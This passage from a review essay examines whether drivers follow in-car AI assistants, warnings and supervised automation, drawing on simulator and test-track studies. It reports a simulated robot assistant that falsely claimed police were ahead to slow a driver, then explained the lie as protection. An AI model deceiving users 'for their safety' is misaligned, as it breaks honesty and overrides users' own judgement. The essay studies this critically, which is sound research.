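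But braking was not a reliable sign that someone had caught the mistake. Twenty people braked after the gross error, and at most 16 of them had noticed it. The others, like people in the silent car, may have braked because they didn't know what the car was about to do.

Several people said they had stopped listening closely because the car had done so well up to then. "Earlier, it knew exactly what was where", one explained. These comments support two of the explanations for excessive deference, past success and lapsed attention. Strikingly, less than two minutes of good driving was enough to have this effect. The short drive may understate the problem, since Andersen and colleagues thought it very unrealistic to expect the same people to notice an error after a much longer period.

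### Mistakes in plain view

*Watch For Failing Objects*, an experiment from 2021, suggests that people can follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them. A self-driving car's AI labelled objects on the road as hazards, and participants had to say in real time whether each label was right. The researchers made the AI wrong more than half the time and let participants see the truth about each object. Participants confirmed most of the real hazards, but also a large share of the false ones. The researchers concluded that the AI's faulty assessments were influencing participants.

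That conclusion needs a comparison with people who judged the same objects without the AI's labels. A cautious participant who ignored the AI and called nine objects in ten a hazard, regardless of what they were, would confirm 90 per cent of the real hazards and 90 per cent of the false ones, and so would look highly compliant. Such caution could be sensible if people answered as they would on a road, where missing a hazard is usually worse than a false alarm.

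Compliance also varied with how frustrating and how mentally and physically demanding people found the task. This fits the idea that people defer partly to save effort, but working with an AI that is usually wrong is also frustrating. People's faith in technology companies was a factor too, which suggests that at least some of them gave weight to what the AI reported. The experiment provides some evidence that people sometimes defer to an AI even when evidence against it is visible. It is weaker evidence that they recognised a false hazard and confirmed it anyway, because someone answering in a hurry may not have taken in what was on the screen.

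### Early mistakes and familiar roads

In the police and crossing experiments, the assistant made no mistakes before its one false statement. Xu and Howard (2020), in *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, examined the effect of a mistake at the start. Participants drove around a virtual college campus and made a series of decisions against a time limit, with guidance from a self-driving AI agent. An early mistake significantly affected how much people said they trusted the agent. The pattern of decisions was similar online and in person.

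The result agrees with Fox and Boehm-Davis's finding that early errors damage trust more than late ones, and it makes sense because a new user has nothing else to judge the assistant by. But the early mistake's effect on trust appeared in survey answers, and people can trust an aid less and still follow it, as Skitka's students did. The experiment also doesn't show how time pressure affects deference, since that would require a group with no time limit.

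Drivers who know the road can recognise a mistake sooner, which may be why errors did more damage in the familiar city in Kantowitz and colleagues' navigation study. A local driver can often tell that a reported jam is unlikely at that hour, and has another route in mind. A visitor who detours around a jam that never existed may never learn that the report was wrong.

So the drivers who are easiest to mislead often have no judgement of their own to override, and those who have one seem readier to rely on it. On the drive to the hospital, everyone was in the visitor's position, with no independent information about police, so we can learn little from the share who slowed down about what drivers do when they know better. A much stronger test would repeat the experiment on roads that half the participants had already driven many times, with a false report that contradicted what they had learned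 there.

### Winning back trust after a lie

At the end of the hospital drive, the simulation told people that there had been no police and had them ask the robot why it had given false information. The robot gave one of five replies:

- It told them they had arrived, with no apology and no admission.
- It said only that it was sorry.
- It said it was sorry for deceiving them.
- It made an emotional apology for the deception and asked for forgiveness.
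- It apologised and explained that it had expected them to drive recklessly in their emotional state, and had lied to slow them down.

Trust, measured by questionnaire, fell whichever reply people received. Online, the size of the change depended on the reply, but accounts conflict on which one worked best. Esposito and colleagues write that the bare "I am sorry" left trust significantly lower than the other replies did. Georgia Tech announced the opposite, that it repaired trust better than the others. The confusion probably comes from a table in the review that lists the *change* in trust as significantly lower after the bare apology. A smaller change here means a smaller loss, so the announcement is probably right.

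If so, the most effective reply was also misleading. A driver who hears only "I am sorry" can blame the false report on a faulty sensor, whereas the three fuller apologies make clear that it was a lie. Research on trust repair treats the two cases differently. *I dont believe you* (2019), an experiment in which a robot broke people's trust during a competitive game, gives the example of an accountant who files a client's taxes wrongly, either through ignorance or on purpose. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that failures of integrity did more damage to people's moral trust in a robot, while failures of competence affected their trust in its performance.

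Whether a false warning comes from a fault or a lie affects what the driver should believe next. A faulty sensor could miss real police as easily as report police who aren't there, so the driver has reason to doubt the assistant's silence as well as its warnings. An assistant that lies to make people slow down gives them reason to doubt its warnings, but not its reports that the road is clear. A driver who mistakes the lie for a fault will therefore misjudge which messages to trust. Designers who count any recovery of trust as a success may end up encouraging drivers to trust the assistant too much.

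People may also be unwilling to accept a lie told for their own safety. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, asked 82 people about robots that might lie to a child or an older adult. Many approved of lying when the stakes were low, as in letting an older person win a game. But 74 per cent gave reasons for always telling the truth when the robot was helping someone sort pills, and 70 per cent did when it was teaching a child to swim. The false police report resembles these high-stakes cases because a life supposedly depended on the driver's decision.

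Apologies have a mixed record even after honest mistakes. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it made things worse. They later found that none of four responses (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three violations, according to a University of Michigan summary.

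More recent experiments suggest that good performance repairs trust better than words do. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how likely a person is to move between high and low trust after each delivery. The probability of moving from low to high trust was 0.21 after a successful delivery. After a failed delivery, it was 0.10 with a long explanation and 0.04 with an apology and a promise. Denying responsibility was the best way to keep trust high, with a probability of 0.88, but the researchers advise against it when the robot is at fault.

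In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, an apology made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. Most people were still willing to try again after the robot failed, 90 per cent after one failure and 63 per cent after two.

The hospital drive ended before the assistant gave any further advice, so it could not show whether drivers would follow it. A small experiment outside the car suggests that lost trust does affect behaviour. In a 2023 study by Rossi and Rossi, which Esposito and colleagues review, 37 people played a memory card game with suggestions from a robot, and wrong suggestions were associated with less willingness to accept later ones. This result may not apply to driving, because card players risk little by refusing a suggestion. A driver who has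 received one false report of police may still slow down at the next, because the consequences of being stopped would be as serious as before.

### Pretended stakes

The drivers in the simulator knew that no friend was really dying. In a real emergency, a stronger wish to save the friend might lead fewer drivers to keep to 20 mph, but the real risk of a crash or an arrest might lead more of them to do so. The simulator therefore can't show what share of real drivers would obey, or even whether that share would be higher or lower than 31 or 45 per cent. The difference between drivers with and without the robot is more trustworthy, provided that both groups took the story equally seriously.

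The emergency story may have had little effect on speeding. Of the 100 people without a robot, 89 sped, perhaps to save the friend, but people also speed in driving games when nothing is at stake. Comparing them with a group sent to the hospital to visit a friend with a broken arm would show how much of the speeding was due to the emergency.

Participants may also have trusted the researchers rather than the robot. In a game, a message about police ahead is normally a hint about what comes next, and players have little reason to suspect that the designer made it false. People in the self-driving simulator may have sat still because they assumed nobody would stage a crash, or because they were curious to see one. Andersen and colleagues accept that their results might have differed if people had faced real danger.

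Imagined danger does have some effect. UC San Diego's *Designing Smart and Autonomous Vehicles* summarises research on self-driving cars that explain their actions wrongly. The wrong explanations had worse effects when people thought the situation was more harmful or the driving was harder. This shows that people respond to differences in pretended risk, but not that they respond as they would to real risk.

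Researchers can't ethically create a real emergency, but they can give people something to lose. In *scammed by robots*, a robot adviser's single false recommendation in the final round of a game cost players all their winnings, and their opinion of robots in general fell, at least temporarily. A driving experiment could pay people for arriving early and fine them for being caught speeding. If arriving three minutes sooner earned £1 and a speeding ticket cost £4, drivers would earn more on average by keeping to the limit whenever the chance of a ticket was above 25 per cent. The researchers could ask drivers to estimate that chance before and after the robot's report. If a driver still put it at 5 per cent after the report but slowed down anyway, it would be hard to explain that choice by saying the robot had persuaded them.

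## Simulator experiments on voice, body, explanation and authority

Car makers can deliver the same advice in a human or robotic voice, with or without a face, and with or without reasons. Researchers usually judge these choices by asking people how much they like or trust the assistant. Fewer experiments also record what drivers do. A feature that people like may have little effect on whether drivers follow the advice.

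### A voice in the fog

The clearest change in behaviour comes from an experiment in which the assistant only explained why the car was going slowly. Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2016), in *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving*, used a virtual reality headset to put 38 people in a self-driving car on a foggy country road. After about half a minute, the car caught up with another doing 60 km/h and stayed behind it. People could take control and overtake at any time. The fog lifted in steps over the four-minute drive, raising visibility from 200 metres to 1,100.

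The researchers paid 6 euros to anyone who stayed behind the slow car throughout and 9 euros to anyone who overtook at the first opportunity. Crashing or speeding reduced the payment to the 6-euro minimum, so nobody could lose money by overtaking.

Some people drove in silence. Others heard a synthetic voice explain why the car was not overtaking, for example because the fog was too dense. The rest heard the same voice and also had a virtual co-driver, a projected human figure in the passenger seat. Converted from percentages, the results were:

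| How far people could see when they took control | No voice (12 people) | Voice (14 people) | Voice and co-driver (12 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 500 metres | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 800 metres | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,100 metres | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Never took control | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Everyone who took control went on to overtake. Hock and colleagues calculated that overtaking safely required a view of about 635 metres. All 12 people in the silent car overtook before they had that view. The voice clearly made people wait longer, but 9 of the 14 who heard it and 7 of the 12 who also saw the co-driver still overtook too early.

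Adding the co-driver to the voice had no detectable effect. People took control after an average of 69 seconds in silence, 155 seconds with the voice, and 136 seconds with the voice and co-driver. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. The groups were so small that the co-driver might have made people wait half a minute longer or take control more than a minute sooner. It was also a poor example of a virtual passenger. Eleven people found it uncanny, and they had to turn their heads to see it because the headset had a narrow field of view.

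The voice affected behaviour without affecting trust, which people in all three groups rated at 5.2 or 5.3 out of 7 after the drive. A belief that the car could detect more than they could see doesn't easily explain the result either, because the researchers had told everyone that its sensors reached exactly as far as human sight. People may have thought the car was better at estimating how much road an overtake needs. Or the voice may have cleared up a misunderstanding, since a driver stuck behind a slow car in silence can't tell whether the automation is holding back as a precaution or is unable to overtake.

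The people who waited may not have gone against their own judgement. Behaviour in the silent group suggests that nearly all of them would otherwise have overtaken, but participants said that boredom and the extra money were strong reasons to overtake, so they may have wanted to without thinking it safe. The messages also didn't tell anyone what to do, so leaving the car in control was reliance, in the broad sense, rather than compliance.

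The people who waited until the advice became too cautious more plausibly deferred to it. The researchers calculated that a view of 800 or 1,100 metres was long enough to overtake, but the voice still described overtaking as risky at those distances. Ten people waited that long, and five of them never overtook, though they could see more than a kilometre of road by the end. But by then overtaking would have gained them less than half a kilometre, or under 50 cents, and some may not have thought that worth the trouble. Nobody in the silent car waited long enough for comparison.

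### Whether a body or a human manner helps

Hock and colleagues had some reason to expect more from the co-driver. In a 2014 experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, people in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice showed stronger physiological signs of trust than people in a self-driving car without them. The experiment added all three features together, so it is hard to know which mattered. A driver who is calm in the car also won't necessarily follow its advice.

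Later studies found that a robot body can improve people's opinion of an assistant. *"Warning!" Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews three of them. People thought the assistant more competent, or trusted it more, when the small humanoid robot NAO delivered its messages, but the car drove without mishap in all three studies.

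Wallbridge and colleagues' three experiments ended in an accident in which a highly automated car pulled out to pass a parked bus and could not stop in time when a pedestrian stepped into the road. In the first experiment, the robot did not increase trust, and some people found the assistant's announcements assertive and risky. When the researchers made the announcements more cautious, the robot increased trust on one measure, especially if it spoke conversationally. In the last experiment, trust rose each time the car passed a parked bus safely and fell sharply after the accident, whatever the assistant looked or sounded like. The car's safety record appears to have mattered much more than the assistant's appearance or speech. But the car did all the driving, so people had no advice to follow or reject.

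University of Glasgow's *Attention-grabbing virtual agents could help improve safety of self-driving cars* (2026) describes experiments comparing two ways of pointing out a hazard, a virtual robot head and a coloured bar with no human features. The 48 volunteers watched dashcam footage, most of them while playing a game in augmented-reality glasses. Just before the footage cut out, either the bar moved under a hazard or the robot head turned to look at it. The volunteers then had to say what the hazard was and what might happen next.

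At first, people playing the game did worse with either cue than people who only watched the road. When the researchers made the bar or the sides of the robot's head turn red as well, the players predicted about 80 per cent of the hazards correctly, as many as the undistracted group. The robot was no better than the bar. When it sweated and trembled, people tried to work out what it was feeling and often missed the hazard.

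In this experiment, a robot's gaze showed no sign of influencing drivers more than a coloured bar did, as it might if they treated an assistant as a social authority. However, directing someone's attention is a much weaker form of influence than telling them what to do. With both the robot and the bar, some volunteers also stopped watching the road closely and waited for the red signal, so people can treat the lack of a warning as a sign of safety even when the machine has no face.

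Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023) found a similar result outside driving. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, they gave 20 teams a voice assistant for a problem-solving task. The assistant's helpfulness affected how much people trusted it and how well the teams did, but how human its voice sounded affected neither.

### Liking an assistant and obeying it

A human-like manner may make an assistant less influential. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarises four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human-like they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers.

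This design records a person's own judgement before the advice arrives, which the driving experiments rarely do. But the announced result is a correlation, and people who describe a machine as human-like may differ from people who don't in other ways, such as how much they think machines know.

In Scott-Sharoni's experiment on moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people liked the human-like voice agent more but listened to the robotic one more. Another experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. People became less cooperative over time with a human-like agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. This result is about retaliation, so it is less relevant to whether people take advice.

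In the last experiment, which used a simulated self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either agent. Georgia Tech nevertheless concludes that "robotic beats relatable" when safety and compliance matter, because the human-like agent had less influence across all four experiments. For drivers, this conclusion goes further than the evidence. The announcement gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the robotic agent's advantage in the car could have been substantial or trivial. Scott-Sharoni's 2025 dissertation makes a more modest claim in its title, which the Georgia Tech Sonification Lab lists as *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*.

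Scott-Sharoni suggests that people see machines as more objective than humans. If so, an assistant's authority comes from sounding like a machine, and makers weaken that authority by giving the assistant a warm personality. This would help protect drivers from bad advice but also make them less likely to follow good advice.

Persuasive techniques may not help much either. In 2024 Stampf and colleagues tried 11 persuasion strategies with 36 participants, and none substantially raised compliance. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, but probably not one as large as the effect of the voice in the fog. Both results make sense if drivers care much more about learning why the car is doing something than about how the assistant puts it.

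### Nine refusals in 240 requests

Drivers may also comply so readily that no feature of the assistant can make much difference. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), Taylor, Wang and Jeon had 30 people make two simulated trips in a conditionally automated car. A humanoid robot, NAO on one trip and Milo on the other, asked them to take control for events such as fog and roadworks. Half the drivers heard only true information from the robot, while one in three pieces of information given to the other half was false. On the first trip the robot gave its reasons at once, and on the second the driver had to ask for them.

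The robots made 240 takeover requests, and drivers refused nine. (The paper describes three takeover events per trip in one place, but its totals imply four.) When drivers had to ask for reasons, those with the inaccurate robot complied significantly less than those with the accurate one. When the robot gave reasons unprompted, the difference was not significant. Taylor and colleagues concluded that explanations had made it harder for drivers to adjust their trust to the robot's accuracy.

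That is a lot to conclude from nine refusals. Working back from the published test statistics, they must have fallen as follows:

| | Accurate robot (15 drivers) | Inaccurate robot (15 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First trip, reasons volunteered | 2 refusals | 3 refusals |
| Second trip, reasons on request | 0 refusals | 4 refusals |

Drivers with the inaccurate robot behaved almost identically on the two trips. The gap between the robots appeared on the second trip mainly because drivers refused the accurate robot's advice twice on the first trip and never on the second. Everyone made the trips in the same order, so practice could explain that change just as well as the change in explanations.

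The significant result is fragile too. Taylor and colleagues' test gave a p-value of 0.035 for the difference on the second trip. An exact test, which is more suitable for such small counts, gives about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If five drivers had refused the inaccurate robot instead of four, the exact test would also have given a p-value below 0.05.

The 231 acceptances don't show deference either. The robot asked drivers to take over when the automation had reached its limits, so taking the wheel was sensible even if some of the information it gave was false. The researchers had told drivers that they could refuse, and the car would avoid the obstacle if they did. But a driver who has just heard that there is fog ahead has little reason to test this by refusing.

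Drivers took control after an average of 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one, a difference of about 25 metres of road at 100 km/h. Taylor and colleagues think that drivers were looking for confirmation before they acted. If so, drivers noticed that the robot was unreliable and checked its requests rather than refusing them. Yet their questionnaire ratings of trust were not significantly lower than those for the accurate robot.

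The two robots looked different, but this had no significant effect on trust. Every driver had a robot, so the experiment can't show whether a voice alone would have worked as well.

### Explanations, right and wrong

Accurate explanations can make people drive better. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2015 simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues. People in that experiment drove most safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only why. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 30 drivers preferred the robot that gave its reasons without being asked, while others found the extra information distracting.

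Drivers may want explanations least when driving is most dangerous, because a long explanation is of little use to someone who has to act before it ends. Wallbridge and colleagues describe a simulation in which the fullest explanations produced the most trust at low levels of risk, but the pattern reversed when the car drove fast in bad weather and pedestrians occasionally ran into the road.

Kaufman and colleagues studied the effect of wrong explanations for correct driving. They had 232 people watch short videos of a self-driving car handling situations such as roadworks and erratic drivers. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with the same lawful driving but a different explanation each time. The table uses a scene in which the car brakes for a pedestrian.

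| Explanation | Example | Average confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | Would rather rely on the car than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Braking for a pedestrian | 5.16 | 36.5% |
| Wrong reason | Braking for a cyclist | 3.68 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | Merging right for a cyclist | 2.84 | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of driving that had not changed. This reaction makes sense if the explanations and the steering rely on the same sensors, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have failed to recognise what is in front of it. If a separate program writes the explanations, people who react this way trust the driving too little. People watching the videos could not know which was the case. Some participants in the self-driving crossing experiment made this distinction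 themselves, trusting the programming more than the voice.

The repeated scenes probably exaggerated the effect. Someone who watches the same drive three times with a different explanation each time can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. Also, participants only said whether they would take control. At the simulated crossing, where people could actually brake, most of those who noticed a small miscount did not brake.

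Explanations that misdescribed the car's action lowered confidence by nearly another half point if acting on them would have caused a crash. People were less comfortable relying on the car in scenes they considered harmful, but a wrong reason reduced their comfort by less in those scenes than in others. This smaller drop complicates UC San Diego's statement that wrong explanations had worse effects in more harmful situations.

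A wrong explanation can alert drivers to bad advice only if they notice that it is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues point out that ordinary people can usually tell when a car misdescribes the road, whereas judging a medical diagnosis, for example, takes expertise. They cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Drivers are in a similar position when an in-car assistant explains a warning about brake pressure or a distant road closure. Its reasons may then make bad advice more convincing, because drivers can't see anything through the windscreen that contradicts them.

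### Calling the assistant trustworthy

A manufacturer or regulator can also try to give an assistant authority by describing it as trustworthy. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 online participants guidelines, attributed to experts, for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". The participants then judged three stories about AI that helped a driver plan, park or steer, and answered questions about such technology in general.

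Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no significant difference to how people judged the stories. On a five-point scale, confidence in driving with the AI averaged 3.42 among those who had read about trustworthy AI and 3.50 among those who had read about reliable AI. The two groups also gave nearly the same ratings of blame and accountability.

The label "trustworthy" did make people expect the technology to be easier to use and consider it more benevolent. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted neither increase, and had expected benevolence to fall. They also tested 13 hypotheses, and if the label had no effect, 13 independent tests at the usual threshold would still produce two or more significant differences about one time in seven. Even if both effects are real, people who think an assistant means well do not necessarily believe it is right. Participants in this study expressed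 no more trust in the technology's ability, which seems more relevant to someone deciding whether to take its advice.

### Assistants built on language models

An assistant built on a language model can combine several of these features, since it can speak fluently, explain itself and answer objections. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names BMW's Intelligent Personal Assistant and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX as commercial systems that use generative AI and can hold a two-way conversation. Many assistants on the market still wait for the driver to speak first, with a phrase such as "Hey, Mercedes". Manufacturers are now working on assistants that volunteer suggestions, which makes it more important to know whether drivers will follow their advice.

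So far, researchers have mostly tested whether people like such suggestions. Susak and colleagues had 19 people drive through a virtual city while an assistant redirected them to parking. A program adjusted the assistant's volume, its appearance and, in one version of the experiment, how much it decided for itself, to find designs that people rated as useful, predictable and undemanding. The ratings improved. But if Scott-Sharoni's findings hold for drivers, tuning an assistant to please them will not necessarily make them follow its advice.

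Drivers can be very willing to accept this kind of help. Susak and colleagues cite an on-road study by Schmidt and colleagues in which a person secretly played the assistant, and drivers accepted 95 per cent of its re-routing suggestions. A driver looking for parking with no particular space in mind loses very little by agreeing.

Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, came closer to testing deference. They connected the language model GPT-4 to a system that recognises objects on the road, and showed 45 experienced drivers images and videos of three emergencies, including a pile-up in severe weather. The drivers wrote down what was happening and at least two suitable responses before seeing the system's answers. Their scores on a trust questionnaire rose.

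This procedure recorded each driver's judgement before the system gave its recommendations. The recommendations matched the drivers' own only moderately, so there were disagreements to study, but the drivers never had to choose between their own answer and the system's. Kim and Park could have asked them to revise their answers, and included some bad advice to see who adopted it. Without these steps, the increase in trust could mean that drivers were ready to defer to the system, or just that they were pleased its recommendations matched much of what they had written.

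Other research tests the assistant without a driver. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the South Korean university KAIST and BMW, assessed how well language models answer as Korean-speaking car assistants. The models were weaker at asking drivers to clarify a request and at offering useful next steps. One of the 13 measures covers how the assistant responds when a driver doubts what it has just said. It should admit the mistake if it was wrong and keep to its answer if it was right. Human judges agreed with one another less on this measure than on most of the others.

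How an assistant responds to an objection could matter more than its voice or face. If it backs down whenever a driver disagrees, it will rarely lead anyone to act against their own judgement, but it will also abandon correct warnings. An assistant that never backs down may correct drivers' mistakes but also persuade them to follow wrong advice. Jeong and colleagues scored the models' replies but did not examine what drivers do after hearing them.

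## Warnings and supervised automation: ignored alarms and missing interventions

A collision warning comes without an explanation, and drivers can't question it. They can judge it only by the road ahead and its past record, and after enough false alarms they respond late or not at all. Drivers can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on cars that steer and brake themselves. After half an hour of faultless automated driving on a test track, some people looked straight at an obstacle and let the car hit it.

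### What false alarms do to later responses

Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, gave 70 people collision alarms in a driving simulator. The alarms were 50, 75 or 100 per cent reliable. They came from the car's console in the first experiment and from positions around the driver in the second, which used the same people. In both experiments, people responded to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable.

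Unreliable alarms deserve less trust, so a weaker response to them isn't necessarily a mistake. But braking can be worthwhile even when a warning is probably false. A needless swerve is more dangerous than a needless stop because it can take the car into another lane or off the road. Even so, ignoring an alarm that is right half the time makes sense only if a needless swerve is at least as bad as the collision that swerving could prevent. Drivers who respond poorly to such an alarm are probably trusting it too little, unless they can see from a quick look at the road that it is false.

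Mistrust can't explain all the collisions, however. Drivers also failed to avoid some after fully reliable alarms.

### Alarms that drivers can understand

Drivers' responses to alarms depend on more than the share that are true. In a 2007 simulator experiment, Lees and Lee compared seemingly random false alarms with unnecessary alarms set off by visible but harmless events. They split 64 drivers into four groups of 16, one of which received no warnings. Half of each group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen. During a 27-minute drive, each driver met 12 harmless events, such as a lorry briefly drifting into their lane, and five that required them to brake or steer.

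| | Accurate system | System with unnecessary alarms | System with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms during the drive | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| True alarms | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| How often drivers braked at the other 12 | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed at those 12 | – | 12 km/h | under 1 km/h |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Both of the less accurate systems were right 29 per cent of the time, but drivers trusted the one with unnecessary alarms far more than the other. A driver who hears an alarm as a lorry drifts over learns that the system detects real vehicles, even if the lorry was no threat, while a driver who hears one on an empty road learns only that the system makes mistakes.

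The difference carried over to real hazards. When a hazard developed slowly enough to watch, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, as did drivers with no warning system. Lees and Lee think the false-alarm group ignored the alarm at first and then had too little time to brake.

Among drivers with no second task, those with a system prone to false alarms took their foot off the accelerator later than those with no system, but among drivers using the touchscreen, those with the system did so sooner. Collisions were rare in every group, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms cause crashes. In the one event that developed very quickly, none of the warning systems made a significant difference.

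Drivers on the road would develop this mistrust much more slowly. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which false alarms occurred 0.45 times per 100 miles. At that rate, a driver would need about 2,700 miles to hear the 12 false alarms that the simulator drivers heard in about 16 miles.

Braking at a false alarm may not be deference, even though the driver has no visible reason to brake. Drivers lost less than 1 km/h, which suggests that they touched the pedal while they checked the road. Each false alarm also sounded about six seconds' drive from one of the harmless events, so some of the braking may have been for traffic. The 82 per cent figure overstates deference because drivers sometimes braked for the same events without an alarm, though less often.

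Designers can't decide on their own which alarms count as unnecessary. In *Unnecessary alarms*, a thesis based on four simulator studies, Kass found that drivers' perceived need for assistance depends on how hazardous the situation seems to them in retrospect. If a well-timed warning makes a driver brake early and nothing happens, the driver may conclude that the situation was never dangerous and the warning was needless.

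### Watching the car hit an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known evidence of drivers failing to overrule a car, which comes from three Swedish test-track experiments with 106 drivers. For 30 minutes, drivers supervised a car that steered and braked for itself. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Of the 76 drivers in the two experiments that tested for crashes this way, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

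Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of those 76 drives. A person in the back seat simulated the automation, and the stationary car was a balloon. Coming over a crest at up to 70 km/h, drivers could first see the balloon about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead hid it again after about three seconds, then moved aside when the balloon was 60 metres away, leaving drivers about three seconds to act. The automated car did not brake or give a warning.

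Before the drive, 16 drivers had read written instructions and 60 had received classroom training. Both groups were told that the system had limits and that they might have to step in if there was an object in the lane. They also knew that they could steer or brake at any time.

| Drivers | Number | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
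| Met the stationary car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Drivers who looked away too long during the half hour had received a reminder message on the instrument panel, followed by added signals such as a sound. Those who had to hold the wheel received similar reminders if they let go. According to Victor and colleagues, the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They did not prevent the crashes, because the drivers who crashed were already looking at the road and many were already holding the wheel.

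None of the 21 drivers braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. Almost all of those who never steered had met the garbage bag, which some may have thought safe to drive over. Of the 30 drivers who met the stationary car, 29 steered, including seven of the eight who hit it. Those seven acted too late, but they had not decided to leave everything to their own car.

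### Overruled judgement or mistaken expectation

The drivers' accounts suggest that most had no contrary judgement to override. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. About 77 per cent said they hadn't realised they needed to do anything, or had realised too late. They had seen the obstacle but hadn't concluded that the car would hit it.

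The other 23 per cent, about five drivers, are the most likely to have deferred to the car. If they knew in time that they should act and still waited for the car, they went against their own judgement. But they may instead have known what to do and done it badly.

The video provides some independent evidence. Drivers with high trust and drivers with low trust first looked surprised at about the same time, typically more than seven seconds before reaching the object. The typical low-trust driver then began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. So high-trust drivers generally noticed something unusual about as early as low-trust drivers did, but took longer to act on it.

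Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts what the senses will detect and reacts when a prediction fails. An approaching obstacle appears to grow, slowly at first and then very fast. Someone driving manually reacts when it grows more than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before anything seems wrong. The researchers cite a 2019 experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which a lead vehicle braked. Drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without warning braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which they knew would not slow the car.

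The link between trust and crashing is less certain than it looks in the table, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit something had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car, and those who had swerved to safety could just as easily remember having doubted it.

Behaviour earlier in the drive doesn't have this weakness. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, studied 54 of the drivers and found that they were more likely to crash if they looked less at the road ahead, kept their gaze unusually fixed on the middle of the road, or were slow to look up after a reminder. An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at identifying who had crashed, but it still needs to be tested on drivers whose data weren't used to build it. Pipkorn and colleagues add that about 70 per cent of those who crashed had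 paid little attention to the road during the half hour. Lapsed attention therefore seems to have contributed to the crashes, even though nobody was looking away at the critical moment.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, found a similar gap between looking and acting. Drivers supervising automation started their first manoeuvre later than drivers in manual control, and had less time left before a collision. There was one significant difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which the researchers thought was probably due to chance.

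Drivers may also be unaware that their judgement has slowed. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University experiment that used a simulated drive of about six kilometres. People using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than those driving manually did, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards, whether a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign or a car with its indicator on.

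The drivers on the test track were wrong to expect the car to cope with an obstacle. The only other vehicle was the one in front, so half an hour of good driving was little evidence of how the car would handle anything else in its path. Steering round the obstacle would also have had almost no downside. The drivers seem to have treated the car's good performance at following another vehicle as evidence that it could avoid obstacles, which is a quite different task. Lee and See call this low specificity of trust.

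Some drivers do not overrule a car because they cannot. In 2023, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a simulator. When the automation reached its limit in a bend, all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. In a second test, the car braked for a hazard that didn't exist, and 25 of the 32 could not override it with the accelerator, although half the group had received the kind of information found in car manuals. A record of what the car did would look the same whether the driver trusted the false braking or was trying to stop it.

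### When sitting still is right

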